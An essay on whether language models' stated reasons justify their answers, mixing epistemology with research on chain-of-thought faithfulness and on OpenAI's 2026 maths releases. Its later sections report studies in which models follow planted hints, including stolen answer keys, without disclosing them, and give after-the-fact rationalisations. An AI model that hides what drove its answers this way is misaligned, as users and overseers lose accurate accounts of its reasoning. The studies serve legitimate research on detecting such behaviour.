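# Whether AI systems can justify their outputs, and how theories of speech differ from theories of action

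## What it means to justify an answer

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to text. If a user asks one why it gave an answer, it will nearly always supply a reason, and the reason usually reads well. Whether that reason justifies the answer is partly a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and the grounds for belief, and partly a question for experiments on the models. A related question is what such systems do. A theory of speech explains what someone does in saying something and when saying it is correct. A theory of action explains what makes behaviour intentional, what explains it and when it succeeds. A theory of speech may be enough for a program that only writes text, while a robot that moves objects seems to require a theory of action as well.

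### How a language model produces an answer and a reason

The basic mechanism is simple to state, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set it out for philosophers. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple units joined by numerical weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for each token that could come next:

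P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

For instance, the token "be" should have a high probability after "To be or not to". The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. A model produces everything it writes by repeating these steps, including the reasons it gives.

The weights come from several stages of training. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts them so that the network better predicts the next token in human writing and computer code, often trillions of words of it. People often write reasons next to their answers, so the model has many examples of reasons in almost any field. The pretrained model can continue a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples of prompts and good responses, and after that they use people's rankings of its responses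 to favour helpful and honest ones. They often do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. A rater who sees only the text can reward a reason for being clear and correct, but cannot check it against the computation inside the network.

The objective used to train a system built this way does not fully describe what the system does. A network that had to predict the ends of many sums may have learned to do sums, and we can find out by testing the trained model. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that such a system "only predicts tokens" and so cannot justify anything. That argument also leaves out the later stages of training.

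A model can give a reason after its answer or before it. A reason given afterward is a self-explanation, an account of why the model gave that answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that such an explanation is one more output, which the network computes from a text that now includes the answer. The explanation may still be correct. Reasoning written before the final answer is a chain of thought, which developers now routinely train their leading models to write. The model generates text the same way in both cases, but a chain of thought is part of the input from which the network computes the answer. It also lets the model work through problems with more steps than a single pass through the network can handle.

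In an affordable-housing experiment on language models, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking for a rationale before the answer changed between one-fifth and more than one-third of the choices studied. This result does not establish that the rationales record how the models chose. The request itself may have shifted the choice, and the rationale may then have fit whatever choice resulted. Researchers need separate tests of faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the output.

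### Justification, explanation and rationalisation

A justification is a reason that supports a claim or an act, and the word can also mean the act of giving such a reason. An explanation is an account of what caused an output, whether or not that cause is a good reason for it. A rationalisation is a reason that is offered for an output but did not produce it. In ordinary English, people can use "why?" to ask for a justification or an explanation, and "because" to introduce any of the three, so the three get confused.

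In the philosophy of action, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an act, from motivating reasons, in the light of which someone acts. In its example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of it, but her own reason may be that it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If that is her motive and she talks about obesity in her speech, she gives a sound justification of the tax and also rationalises her own decision. So a reason offered as a rationalisation may or may not be a good one. The encyclopedia also describes reasons that merely explain an act. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but she is innocent, and nothing favours killing her.

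Rationalising does not require dishonesty either. Cognitive scientists have found that people can give convincing reasons even for choices that an experimenter has covertly manipulated, and *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) applies this finding to language models. It concludes that a model that gives a plausible rationale for a decision should be credited with generating a rationale, but not yet with explaining the decision. That seems right, and it also applies to a good deal of human talk.

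Two further distinctions come from epistemology. The first is between being justified and justifying. In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* (1985), William Alston describes being justified as a state and justifying as an activity. Someone may be justified in believing that there is milk on the table because she sees it there, even if she has done nothing to show anyone that it is there. Most epistemologists have followed Alston and treated the activity as optional, a report on a status the belief already has. Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, disagrees. He observes that people who are asked what they base a belief on usually think about the evidence and hardly at all about their own psychology. We also treat their answers as settling what the belief rests on. If someone cites a convicted felon's word as her reason for believing a suspect innocent, we ask whether she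 is really willing to rest her belief on it. On Leite's view, being justified ordinarily depends on being able to defend a belief adequately when asked, and stating a reason can make it one's reason.

The other distinction is between having a good reason and believing on the basis of it. Silva and Oliveira give the usual definitions in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*. A person has propositional justification for a claim if she has sufficient reasons to believe it, even if she never does. She has doxastic justification only if she also believes the claim and her belief is connected to those reasons in the appropriate way. A juror may know that the defendant had a motive, had threatened the victim and left fingerprints on the weapon, yet convict on a whim. Her belief that the defendant is guilty is then doxastically unjustified, even though she has sufficient reasons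 for it.

The basing relation is philosophers' term for the link between a belief and the reasons it actually rests on. The most common proposal is that the reason must cause the belief, but only in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* repeats Alvin Plantinga's example of a man who suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills hot tea on his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief but is not part of his evidence for it. A rival proposal requires the person to believe that the reason supports the conclusion. Philosophers have not agreed on an account, which matters when someone claims to have shown that a model's answer does or does not rest on its stated reason.

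### Is 221 prime?

Suppose a user asks a model whether 221 is prime, and the model correctly answers no. Consider two reasons it might give.

"Because 13 × 17 = 221" supports the answer that 221 is not prime. Thirteen seventeens are 130 + 91, which is 221, and a number with factors other than 1 and itself is not prime. A reader can check this in a few seconds without knowing anything about the source, and the equation would support the answer just as well if it had appeared in a string of random characters.

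"Because I tried dividing by 13" is a report about a process, and it may be false even though the answer is right. The model could have reached "no" in other ways. Its training text may have contained the factors of 221. It may have noticed that 221 = 15² − 2² = (15 − 2)(15 + 2). It may have guessed, and "no" is a decent guess because about two-thirds of odd three-digit numbers are not prime. Even a true report would support the answer only when combined with the fact that the division left no remainder.

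There are, then, four separate questions to ask about a reason that a model gives:

1. Does the reason support the answer?
2. Did the reason produce the answer?
3. Does the model know what produced the answer?
4. Does the model stand behind the reason?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. If the model guesses "no" and then writes out the factors, theReason it gives is conclusive but played no part in producing the answer, so it is both a justification and a rationalisation. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much this matters. In an example of Keith Lehrer's, a superstitious lawyer believes that his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. He then finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and recognises that it is sound, but only his faith in the cards is strong enough to sustain the belief. Lehrer held that the argument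 could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman replied that if the cards alone fix the belief, it is neither justified nor knowledge. A user who only wants to know about 221 does not need to resolve this dispute, since the factors settle the matter. But a user who wants to know whether to trust the model's next answer, when she cannot check it, has more reason to side with Goldman.

A model can report its process correctly without knowing what that process was. Suppose that the network did compute something like a division by 13, and the model then writes "I tried dividing by 13". The report is true, but only by luck if the model wrote it just because people who answer such questions tend to write that sort of thing. Standing behind a reason is different from both reporting the process and knowing it, because it concerns how the speaker responds to later challenges. If the user objects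 that 13 × 17 is really 231, a speaker who stands behind the reason will defend it, or withdraw it and reconsider the answer. This is roughly what the philosopher Robert Brandom means by a commitment, something a speaker becomes answerable for by making a claim.

Language models sometimes justify a wrong answer with a false claim that they reject when asked about it separately. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether each of 500 prime numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677, but the product is 9,685. When the researchers asked in a fresh session whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 said it was not. They ran similar tests on US senators and flight connections. Across the three sets of questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims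 when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

The order of the text largely explains this. In more than 95% of cases the first token was already "yes" or "no", so the network had to settle a many-step problem in one pass. The model wrote the factorisation afterwards, so it cannot have produced the answer. It looks like a continuation that fits the answer already given. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the question, the reasoning came first and errors on the prime numbers fell to 10% or below. The original error rates need careful interpretation because they come from 2023 models and every number in the set was prime, so a model that tended to say "no" would do very badly. The finding about reasons is more reliable because it rests on comparing what a model wrote to support an answer with what the same model wrote when it had no answer to support.

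### Describing how to carry a cup, and carrying it

In all of this, the question, the answer and the reason are strings of words. Carrying a cup of coffee, full to the brim, across a room is a different sort of task. A good description of how to do it might be "hold the cup low, keep the elbow loose, take short steps and slow down before the turn." The description can be true or false, and a reader can ask for the reasons behind it. The writer can spend all afternoon on it and correct it later, and need never have held a cup.

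Carrying a cup of coffee succeeds if the coffee stays in the cup. The carrier has to respond to the liquid as it moves, with small wrist corrections that few people could put into words, and a correction made half a second late doesn't help. Someone can be very good at this and very bad at describing it, or the other way round. Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how (being able to do something intelligently) and knowing that (knowing a fact) starts from cases like this.

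We can still ask the person carrying the coffee for her reasons. If she says "I slowed down because of the turn," that might be a good reason for slowing down, but it might not be what slowed her, as with the Chancellor and her tax. Even if she answered every question about the carrying perfectly, she would still have to get the coffee across the room. A model that only writes can be right about the cup without having to carry it. A robot with the cup in its gripper does have to carry it, and may spill the coffee even if it gives an excellent account of what it is doing.

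## Reasons that support an answer whoever gives them

The factors of 221 show that it is not prime no matter who writes them down. Some philosophers doubt that anything similar holds for what language models write in general. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a language model to continue text plausibly.
2. Training of that kind is indifferent to truth, since a plausible falsehood scores as well as a plausible truth.
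3. A reason produced with such indifference cannot justify anything.
4. So a model's reasons do not justify its answers, and when an answer is true, that is luck.

Most of the dispute is over whether the training really is indifferent to truth, and whether it would matter if it were.

### Bullshit and mirages

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made the best-known case that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth in their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit". They take the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar has to track the truth to steer people away from it, whereas a bullshitter, such as a student bluffing through an essay on a novel he hasn't read, does not care whether what he says is true. They call bullshit hard if the speaker also means to mislead people about what he is up to, and soft if he does not. They think that ChatGPT's output, including its true sentences,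 is at least soft bullshit, because its makers designed it to produce convincing text and not to represent the world.

Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit applies to agents and that a chatbot is not one. The soft definition avoids this objection because it requires only a lack of concern for truth, and anything without attitudes lacks that concern. But a pocket calculator lacks it too, and we still trust its sums because they are reliably right. So a lack of concern for truth does not disqualify a reason, and the sceptic needs to show that the process that produced it is unreliable.

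Calling a text bullshit doesn't settle whether its reasons are good. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's remark that bullshit "need not be false". A student bluffing in an essay about a novel might copy a valid argument from the back cover, and the argument would still be valid, though we shouldn't believe anything just because he says it.

Hunter Kallay and Kristina Gehrman, two philosophers at the University of Tennessee, argue for the conclusion about luck in a guest essay for VentureBeat. They call a model's true outputs Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Their example comes from Dharmottara, a Buddhist philosopher in eighth-century India. Travellers looking for water on a hot day mistake a mirage for it, but when they reach the spot they find water under a rock. They were right that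 there was water there, but hardly anyone would say they knew it. On Kallay and Gehrman's view, a model's assertion is like the mirage. Good evidence for the assertion probably exists somewhere in the training data, like the water under the rock, but it "played no role" in the output. If a user asks for a justification, she gets what they call a Gettier justification, which is text that mimics a real one.

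The comparison with a mirage overstates how much luck is involved when a model is right. A model's output depends heavily on its training data, whereas the mirage has no connection to the water under the rock. If a model writes that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, it does so because many people wrote this, and some of them had measured it. Kallay and Gehrman accept that a model trained on good data will quite likely be right. If mirages quite likely had water under them, travellers who had learned this could reasonably use them to find water.

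Luck is an even worse description where a system has learned a general method. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* offers a way to make this precise. It defines the intelligence density of a system S as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where N(S) is the number of independent outputs that S can produce and C(S) is the length of a full description of S. A multiplication table needs a new entry for every product, so its density falls towards zero as the table grows. A procedure for multiplying has a fixed length and covers numbers of any size, so its density grows without limit, and on the paper's definition such a system knows its domain. This is a thin sense of "know", and a model that multiplied short numbers well and long ones badly would not meet it. Still, a system that gets any number of products right by one fixed procedure is not getting them right by luck.

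Dharmottara's travellers are also no longer in a Gettier case once they lift the rock, because they then believe there is water because they can see it. Similarly, a user who works through a model's calculation no longer relies on the model. Kallay and Gehrman come close to granting this when they describe programmers who let a model draft code and then apply their own expertise to it. They worry mainly about people who ask a model because they lack expertise. The argument is strong for these people, who have to rely on the model's answer and so need some reason to think the model is reliable.

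### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science usually separate a claim's origin from its support. In 1938, Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which people test it. A chemist might get the structure of a molecule from a dream. She would still test the structure by measurement, because the dream isn't evidence for or against it.

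Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, use this distinction to argue that language models only do discovery. They say the models generate candidate explanations, as someone who sees a wet lawn might suggest that it rained, but do not test them against reality unless developers attach other systems, which "only proves the point". This does show that generating a claim is different from testing it, but the text may still contain a justification, because a reader can do the testing. People often divide the work this way, as when one mathematician finds a proof and a colleague checks it.

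A reader has everything she needs to assess a calculation, a proof or a quotation from a document in front of her. But if a model writes "A large trial found that the drug works" and she cannot look up the trial, she has only the model's word for it. The trial supports the claim if it exists and found this, but she cannot confirm either, so how the model came to write the sentence matters a great deal. The premise that indifference rules out justification is therefore false for reasons that a reader can check, and close to true for reasons that she has to take on trust.

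How far to trust an answer because a model gave it depends partly on how the model was trained. The premise that training ignores whether answers are true is out of date for some subjects. Developers now use reinforcement learning with verified rewards, in which a program scores each answer by comparing it with a known solution or running a formal check on it. If two answers are equally fluent and one is false, the false one scores lower.

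Proofs were harder to fit into this scheme because they have no single final answer to compare. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," the mathematician Terence Tao said in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, with three former medallists grading its proofs. The company credited recent advances in reinforcement learning but did not explain how it had rewarded proofs in training, so the result is weak evidence about verified rewards. According to a contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, one cheap substitute for human graders is to train on problems translated into a formal language, in which a program can check the proofs.

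Such rewards remove the indifference only for what the checker covers. A checker that tests only the final answer gives full marks to a right answer with a bad reason. No program can check most of what people ask about, such as whether to change jobs or how to word a will. For those questions, developers still rely heavily on ratings, and a rater may well prefer a convincing falsehood.

### Proofs that a computer can check

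A proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is the clearest example of a reason that doesn't depend on its author. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem in Lean and then a proof, in which every step must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. A checking program rejects the file if any step fails, and the result is the same whoever wrote the file. An author can mark a gap in the proof with the word "sorry", which the program reports. When OpenAI announced ten results from its Astra model in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean files had a "sorry" count of zero.

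OpenAI's next large release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that a wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, and that OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts. A reader could see that the sign was wrong without knowing how the model works.

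When a proof has no Lean version, people have to check it, and often very few can. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, found seven notable, and found that only one had a Lean check. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The same article quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. If that manuscript contains a valid proof, the proof supports the theorem even though it gave this reader no reason to believe it.

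A successful Lean check does not show that the theorem was translated correctly from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean, or that the result is new or worth having. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two and found that they did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If both are right, a justification exists, but the published paper still needs to be checked separately.

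The same article covers OpenAI's announcement in late October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework fundamental to modern physics, exists in the mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced that it is correct, so for now outsiders cannot check it and have only OpenAI's word.

### What readers can learn from a reason

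Many people who ask a model for a reason cannot check it much better than they could check those 1,147 pages. A little probability shows what they stand to learn. Suppose that a model is right nine times in ten, so the odds that a given answer is right are 9 to 1. If the reader then sees a reason that looks good, the odds become

9 × P(reason looks good | answer right) / P(reason looks good | answer wrong)

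If 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones come with a reason that looks good to her, the odds that an answer is right stay at 9 to 1, and she has learned nothing, although she may well feel surer. If she can check reasons, and 95% of right answers but only 19% of wrong ones come with a reason that passes her check, the odds rise to 45 to 1. A reason she cannot check can therefore persuade her without supporting the answer, because the qualities that impress her, such as fluency or an orderly layout, are as common in bad reasons as in good ones.

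Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tried to measure this. They use the term error verifiability for how well a justification enables a reader to judge whether an answer is correct. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader who sees only the answer judges it correctly. Then they add the justification, find the share of correct judgments in each group, and average the four shares:

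v_bal = ¼ (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP)

TP and FN are the right answers that the reader had accepted and rejected, respectively. TN and FP are the wrong answers that she had rejected and accepted. If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time. But her v_bal is only 0.5, the same as for guessing, because she scores 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong answers.

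In the human part of the study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to 40 competition-style maths questions. Half of the answers were wrong. The students judged 83.6% correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. Each student judged eight answers each way, so the gap is about four judgments out of 152, which is too few to show that justifications did harm. But there is no sign that they helped, at least for students who could do much of the maths themselves. Language models acting as judges improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with the justification. They also reached 85.0% without it if they could first work on the question in a short scratchpad, so the justification may just have replaced that working.

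The larger comparisons rest on model judges, whose agreement with the students was only moderate. In one test, Tulu3.1-8B, a small open model, gave wrong answers to school maths questions that a judge accepted after seeing only the answer. When judges also saw the justification, they caught 71.7% of these errors before the model's preference training and 60.2% after it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training makes bad justifications more fluent and so removes clues to the error. More accurate models also tended to have lower v_bal scores. This may partly be a selection effect, since strong models make their remaining mistakes on hard questions, where errors are difficult to spot.

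Revising justifications helped when it drew on information from outside them. In maths, v_bal rose by 0.02 to 0.08 when a model compared the justification with other answers to the same question and pointed out where they conflicted. For factual questions, it rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked each claim and the rewritten text flagged the doubtful ones. Rewriting justifications in a simpler or more structured style did not reliably help, and making them sound less certain did very little.

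A model can also give readers something to check by quoting its evidence. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, illustrate this with an invented case from content moderation. Someone posts that he "just had some b****'n great barbecue", and a model decides to remove the comment. A moderator who sees only the model's explanation, that a certain word in the comment is a personal attack, may well agree, but if the model quotes the comment, she can see that the user is praising a restaurant.

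Elbakian and Carton then asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 to label documents and quote their evidence, and compared the quotations with passages that people had marked. They used an F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the marked evidence and quotes little else. On Wikipedia comments that might contain personal attacks, GPT-4's F1 score was 0.85 when its label was right and 0.15 when the label was wrong. The scoring probably exaggerates how well a poor match signals a wrong label, because the annotators marked evidence only in comments they considered attacks, so anything GPT-4 quoted from a harmless comment counted as an error. On a reading-comprehension test, the scores were much closer, at 0.71 and 0.59. The study had no human readers, so it does not show that the quotations would help moderators catch more mistakes.

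A true reason that a reader can check may not be enough to justify a decision. In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) simulated a decision-maker who labels criminal defendants as high-risk or low-risk and wants to defend every label. They used records from Broward County, Florida, and produced the justifications with a statistical template instead of a language model. Each justification cited at most two facts, such as a defendant's current charge and number of earlier convictions, and stated that people who shared them were significantly more or less likely to reoffend than defendants overall. Anyone could confirm these claims from past records, and none of the justifications mentioned race.

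The researchers found a justification for either label in 846 of the 1,235 test cases (68%). They could defend 88% of the decisions of a simulated system that sorted defendants by race, and 83% of the decisions of a system that chose at random. The method is to search through many combinations of facts and present one that fits the decision. A defendant may belong to one group that reoffends more than average and to another that reoffends less, and he hears only about the group that supports the decision.

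No further fact can undo a valid proof, so it doesn't matter who chose it or what they left out. But a statistical reason can be true and still lose its force once the rest of the evidence comes in, so a reader has to ask how someone selected it, even if she has confirmed that it is true. A single defendant usually can't find this out, but an outsider with access to all the decisions has a better chance. Zhou and Joachims took the cases that each justification could apply to and measured how often the system had made the same decision in them. For the system that sorted by race, the average was 62% when justifications could use only the permitted facts and 92% when they could also use race. For the original risk scores, it rose only from 67% to 69%.

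## Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A model can write "13 × 17 = 221" before answering that 221 is not prime, and still have reached the answer some other way. Whether the answer came from the equation is a question about the basing relation. If basing requires the right kind of causation, a language model's answer is based on the equation only if it depends on the equation's content. Suppose the extra text helped only by giving the network more room to compute, so that unrelated text of the same length would have helped just as much. Then the text caused the answer, but the answer is not based on the equation.

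A chain of thought is unfaithful when it doesn't match what produced the output, either because it leaves out something that mattered or because it includes something that didn't. If a model copies "not prime" from a note in the prompt and its chain describes a long division, the chain is unfaithful in both ways. Researchers look for omissions mainly by planting a hint in the prompt, and for steps that didn't matter by deleting or altering parts of the chain. They can also look inside the network to see when it reached an answer. The network has both the question and the chain as input when it answers, but it may use only the question.

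### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added hints towards a particular answer to prompts, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains the logic with a causal diagram. If a question could affect the answer only through the chain, a hint that did not change the chain should not change the answer. The answers did change, so the hint must have affected them by a route that the chain did not describe.

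The hint may have influenced the answer without going through the chain of thought. Or it may have slanted the chain of thought, so that the model read ambiguous evidence in favour of the suggested answer and then answered based on that reading. In the second case, the stated reasons did help to produce the answer, but the unstated hint had selected them, much as a search for a convenient statistic selected the reasons given to defendants in Zhou and Joachims's simulation. The user needs to know about the hint in either case.

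For example, suppose a researcher asks a model 100 questions with four options each, then asks them again with a hint that points to an option the model did not choose. The model switches to the hinted option on 30 questions, and its chain of thought mentions the hint on 9 of those. The disclosure rate counts only the 30 questions on which the hint seems to have mattered, so it is 9/30, or 30%.

Some of the 30 answers might have switched anyway, since models can change their answers when the wording of a prompt changes at all. To estimate how many, the researcher can count switches to options that nobody hinted at. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes a study that made this comparison and found significantly more switches to the hinted option. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 answers switched to one of the two remaining options, or 5 to each. If the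 hinted option would also have gained 5 by chance, the hint caused about 25 of its 30 switches. The chains in the other 5 cases had no influence to disclose. If all 9 mentions belong to the 25, the corrected rate is 9/25, or 36%. More generally, for questions with k options,

corrected rate = m / (s − r / (k − 2))

where s is the number of switches to the hinted option, r is the number of switches to other options, and m is the number of chains that mention the hint after a switch to it. The correction assumes that the hinted option was no more tempting than the others to begin with, which is reasonable if the researcher picked it at random.

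In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before they answer. Young reports that they used six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When they used reinforcement learning that rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models came to rely heavily on the hints but mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

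Young then ran a similar test on twelve open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. He used 300 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In other hints, the option appeared as the answer in the question's metadata, in an automated grader's key or in a stolen answer key. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted option, which was always wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation, and two models with 32 billion weights each had rates of 56.3% and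 81.0%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge used a broader standard. Whatever the causes, neither figure can be a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1. Both could also overstate the rate in ordinary use, where most cues in a prompt are sound. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

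A reader who sees only the final answer learns much less than one who also sees the thinking text. For *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 responses that gave the hinted answer instead of the correct one, and searched the thinking text and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. The words appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of responses, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 final answers.

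These counts are rough. Words on Young's list, such as "source" and "evaluation", can appear for other reasons, especially in a text thousands of words long, so the search may overstate how often the thinking text refers to the hint. Young's definition, as worded, would also cover responses that would have been wrong in the same way without a hint. And because the prompt told the models to select one option, a short final answer that doesn't mention the professor isn't a false account of anything, though the reader can't find out about him from it.

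### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

A model might write "The professor thinks it's B, but let me work it out" in its chain of thought, then give a physics argument for B, mentioning the hint but presenting the physics as its reason. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) found that the results depend heavily on whether this counts as disclosure. It scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested", gave a rate of 74.4%. When a panel of three language models also reviewed the cases the search had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, the rate was the 69.7% already mentioned.

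The gap between the panel method and the Sonnet judge depended heavily on the kind of hint:

| Hint | Switched answers | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
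| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the panel method counted 883 chains as faithful that Sonnet did not, and Sonnet counted 2 that the panel method did not. The method also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet's judgments.

Young does not claim that any of the methods is correct, and he had no human labels to compare them with. The question Sonnet was used to answer is closer to the basing relation. If the professor's opinion changed the answer but the chain of thought attributes it to the physics, the chain misstates the basis for the answer, even though it mentions the professor. But a mention is enough for someone who only wants a warning that a hint was present.

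Some researchers deny that a chain of thought is unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. The dispute matters because many people use chains of thought to interpret models. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against this practice and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way of interpreting the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that the evidence of unfaithfulness relies too heavily on the hint test. It argues that treating a chain as unfaithful because it omits a hint assumes that a network's computation can be cleanly expressed as a step-by-step narrative.

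The hint test counts only cases in which the answer switched to the hinted option. Except for switches that would have happened anyway, the hint caused the change, and most people who ask for an account of a decision want to know what caused it. An explanation that omits the hint leaves this out, though it can still be accurate about other influences, and any short text must leave out most of what happens in a network.

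The objection is much stronger when the cue changed nothing. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answers despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of instances, and that many models did not mention the cue in these cases either. It calls this hidden unfaithfulness, but an account of what produced the answer can reasonably leave out a cue that made no difference.

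The hint test also works only on models that follow hints. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used the hints in its prompts much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all, which made the company's existing tests less informative. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes this report but is more hopeful about the method.

### Deleting and altering steps

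In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues instead altered the chain itself. They cut chains short to see whether the missing part would have changed the answer. They inserted mistakes, because a model that relies on its steps should carry a mistake through to its answer. They also paraphrased chains to check whether the model depended on the meaning of the text or on its exact wording. According to Young, they found that the Claude models they tested relied on their chains much more in some tasks than in others.

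Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran a finer version of this test on 16 models. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and recorded whether the answer changed, and they also presented each sentence by itself. Their measures are:

necessity = share of steps whose removal changes the answer

sufficiency = share of steps that recover the answer by themselves

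score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, necessity was 0.1% and sufficiency 98.2%, meaning that nearly any sentence of its reasoning could be removed without changing the answer and nearly any single sentence was enough to reach it. For OpenAI's o4-mini, necessity was 88.3% and sufficiency 1.6%. On school maths problems, necessity was 8.8% for GPT-5.4, 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 91.3% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

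Basu and Chakraborty call a model's reasoning genuine if it improves accuracy and its individual steps matter, scaffolding if it improves accuracy but no particular step matters, and decoration if it doesn't improve accuracy and no particular step matters. They conclude that most leading models write decorative reasoning, and they attribute the exceptions to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

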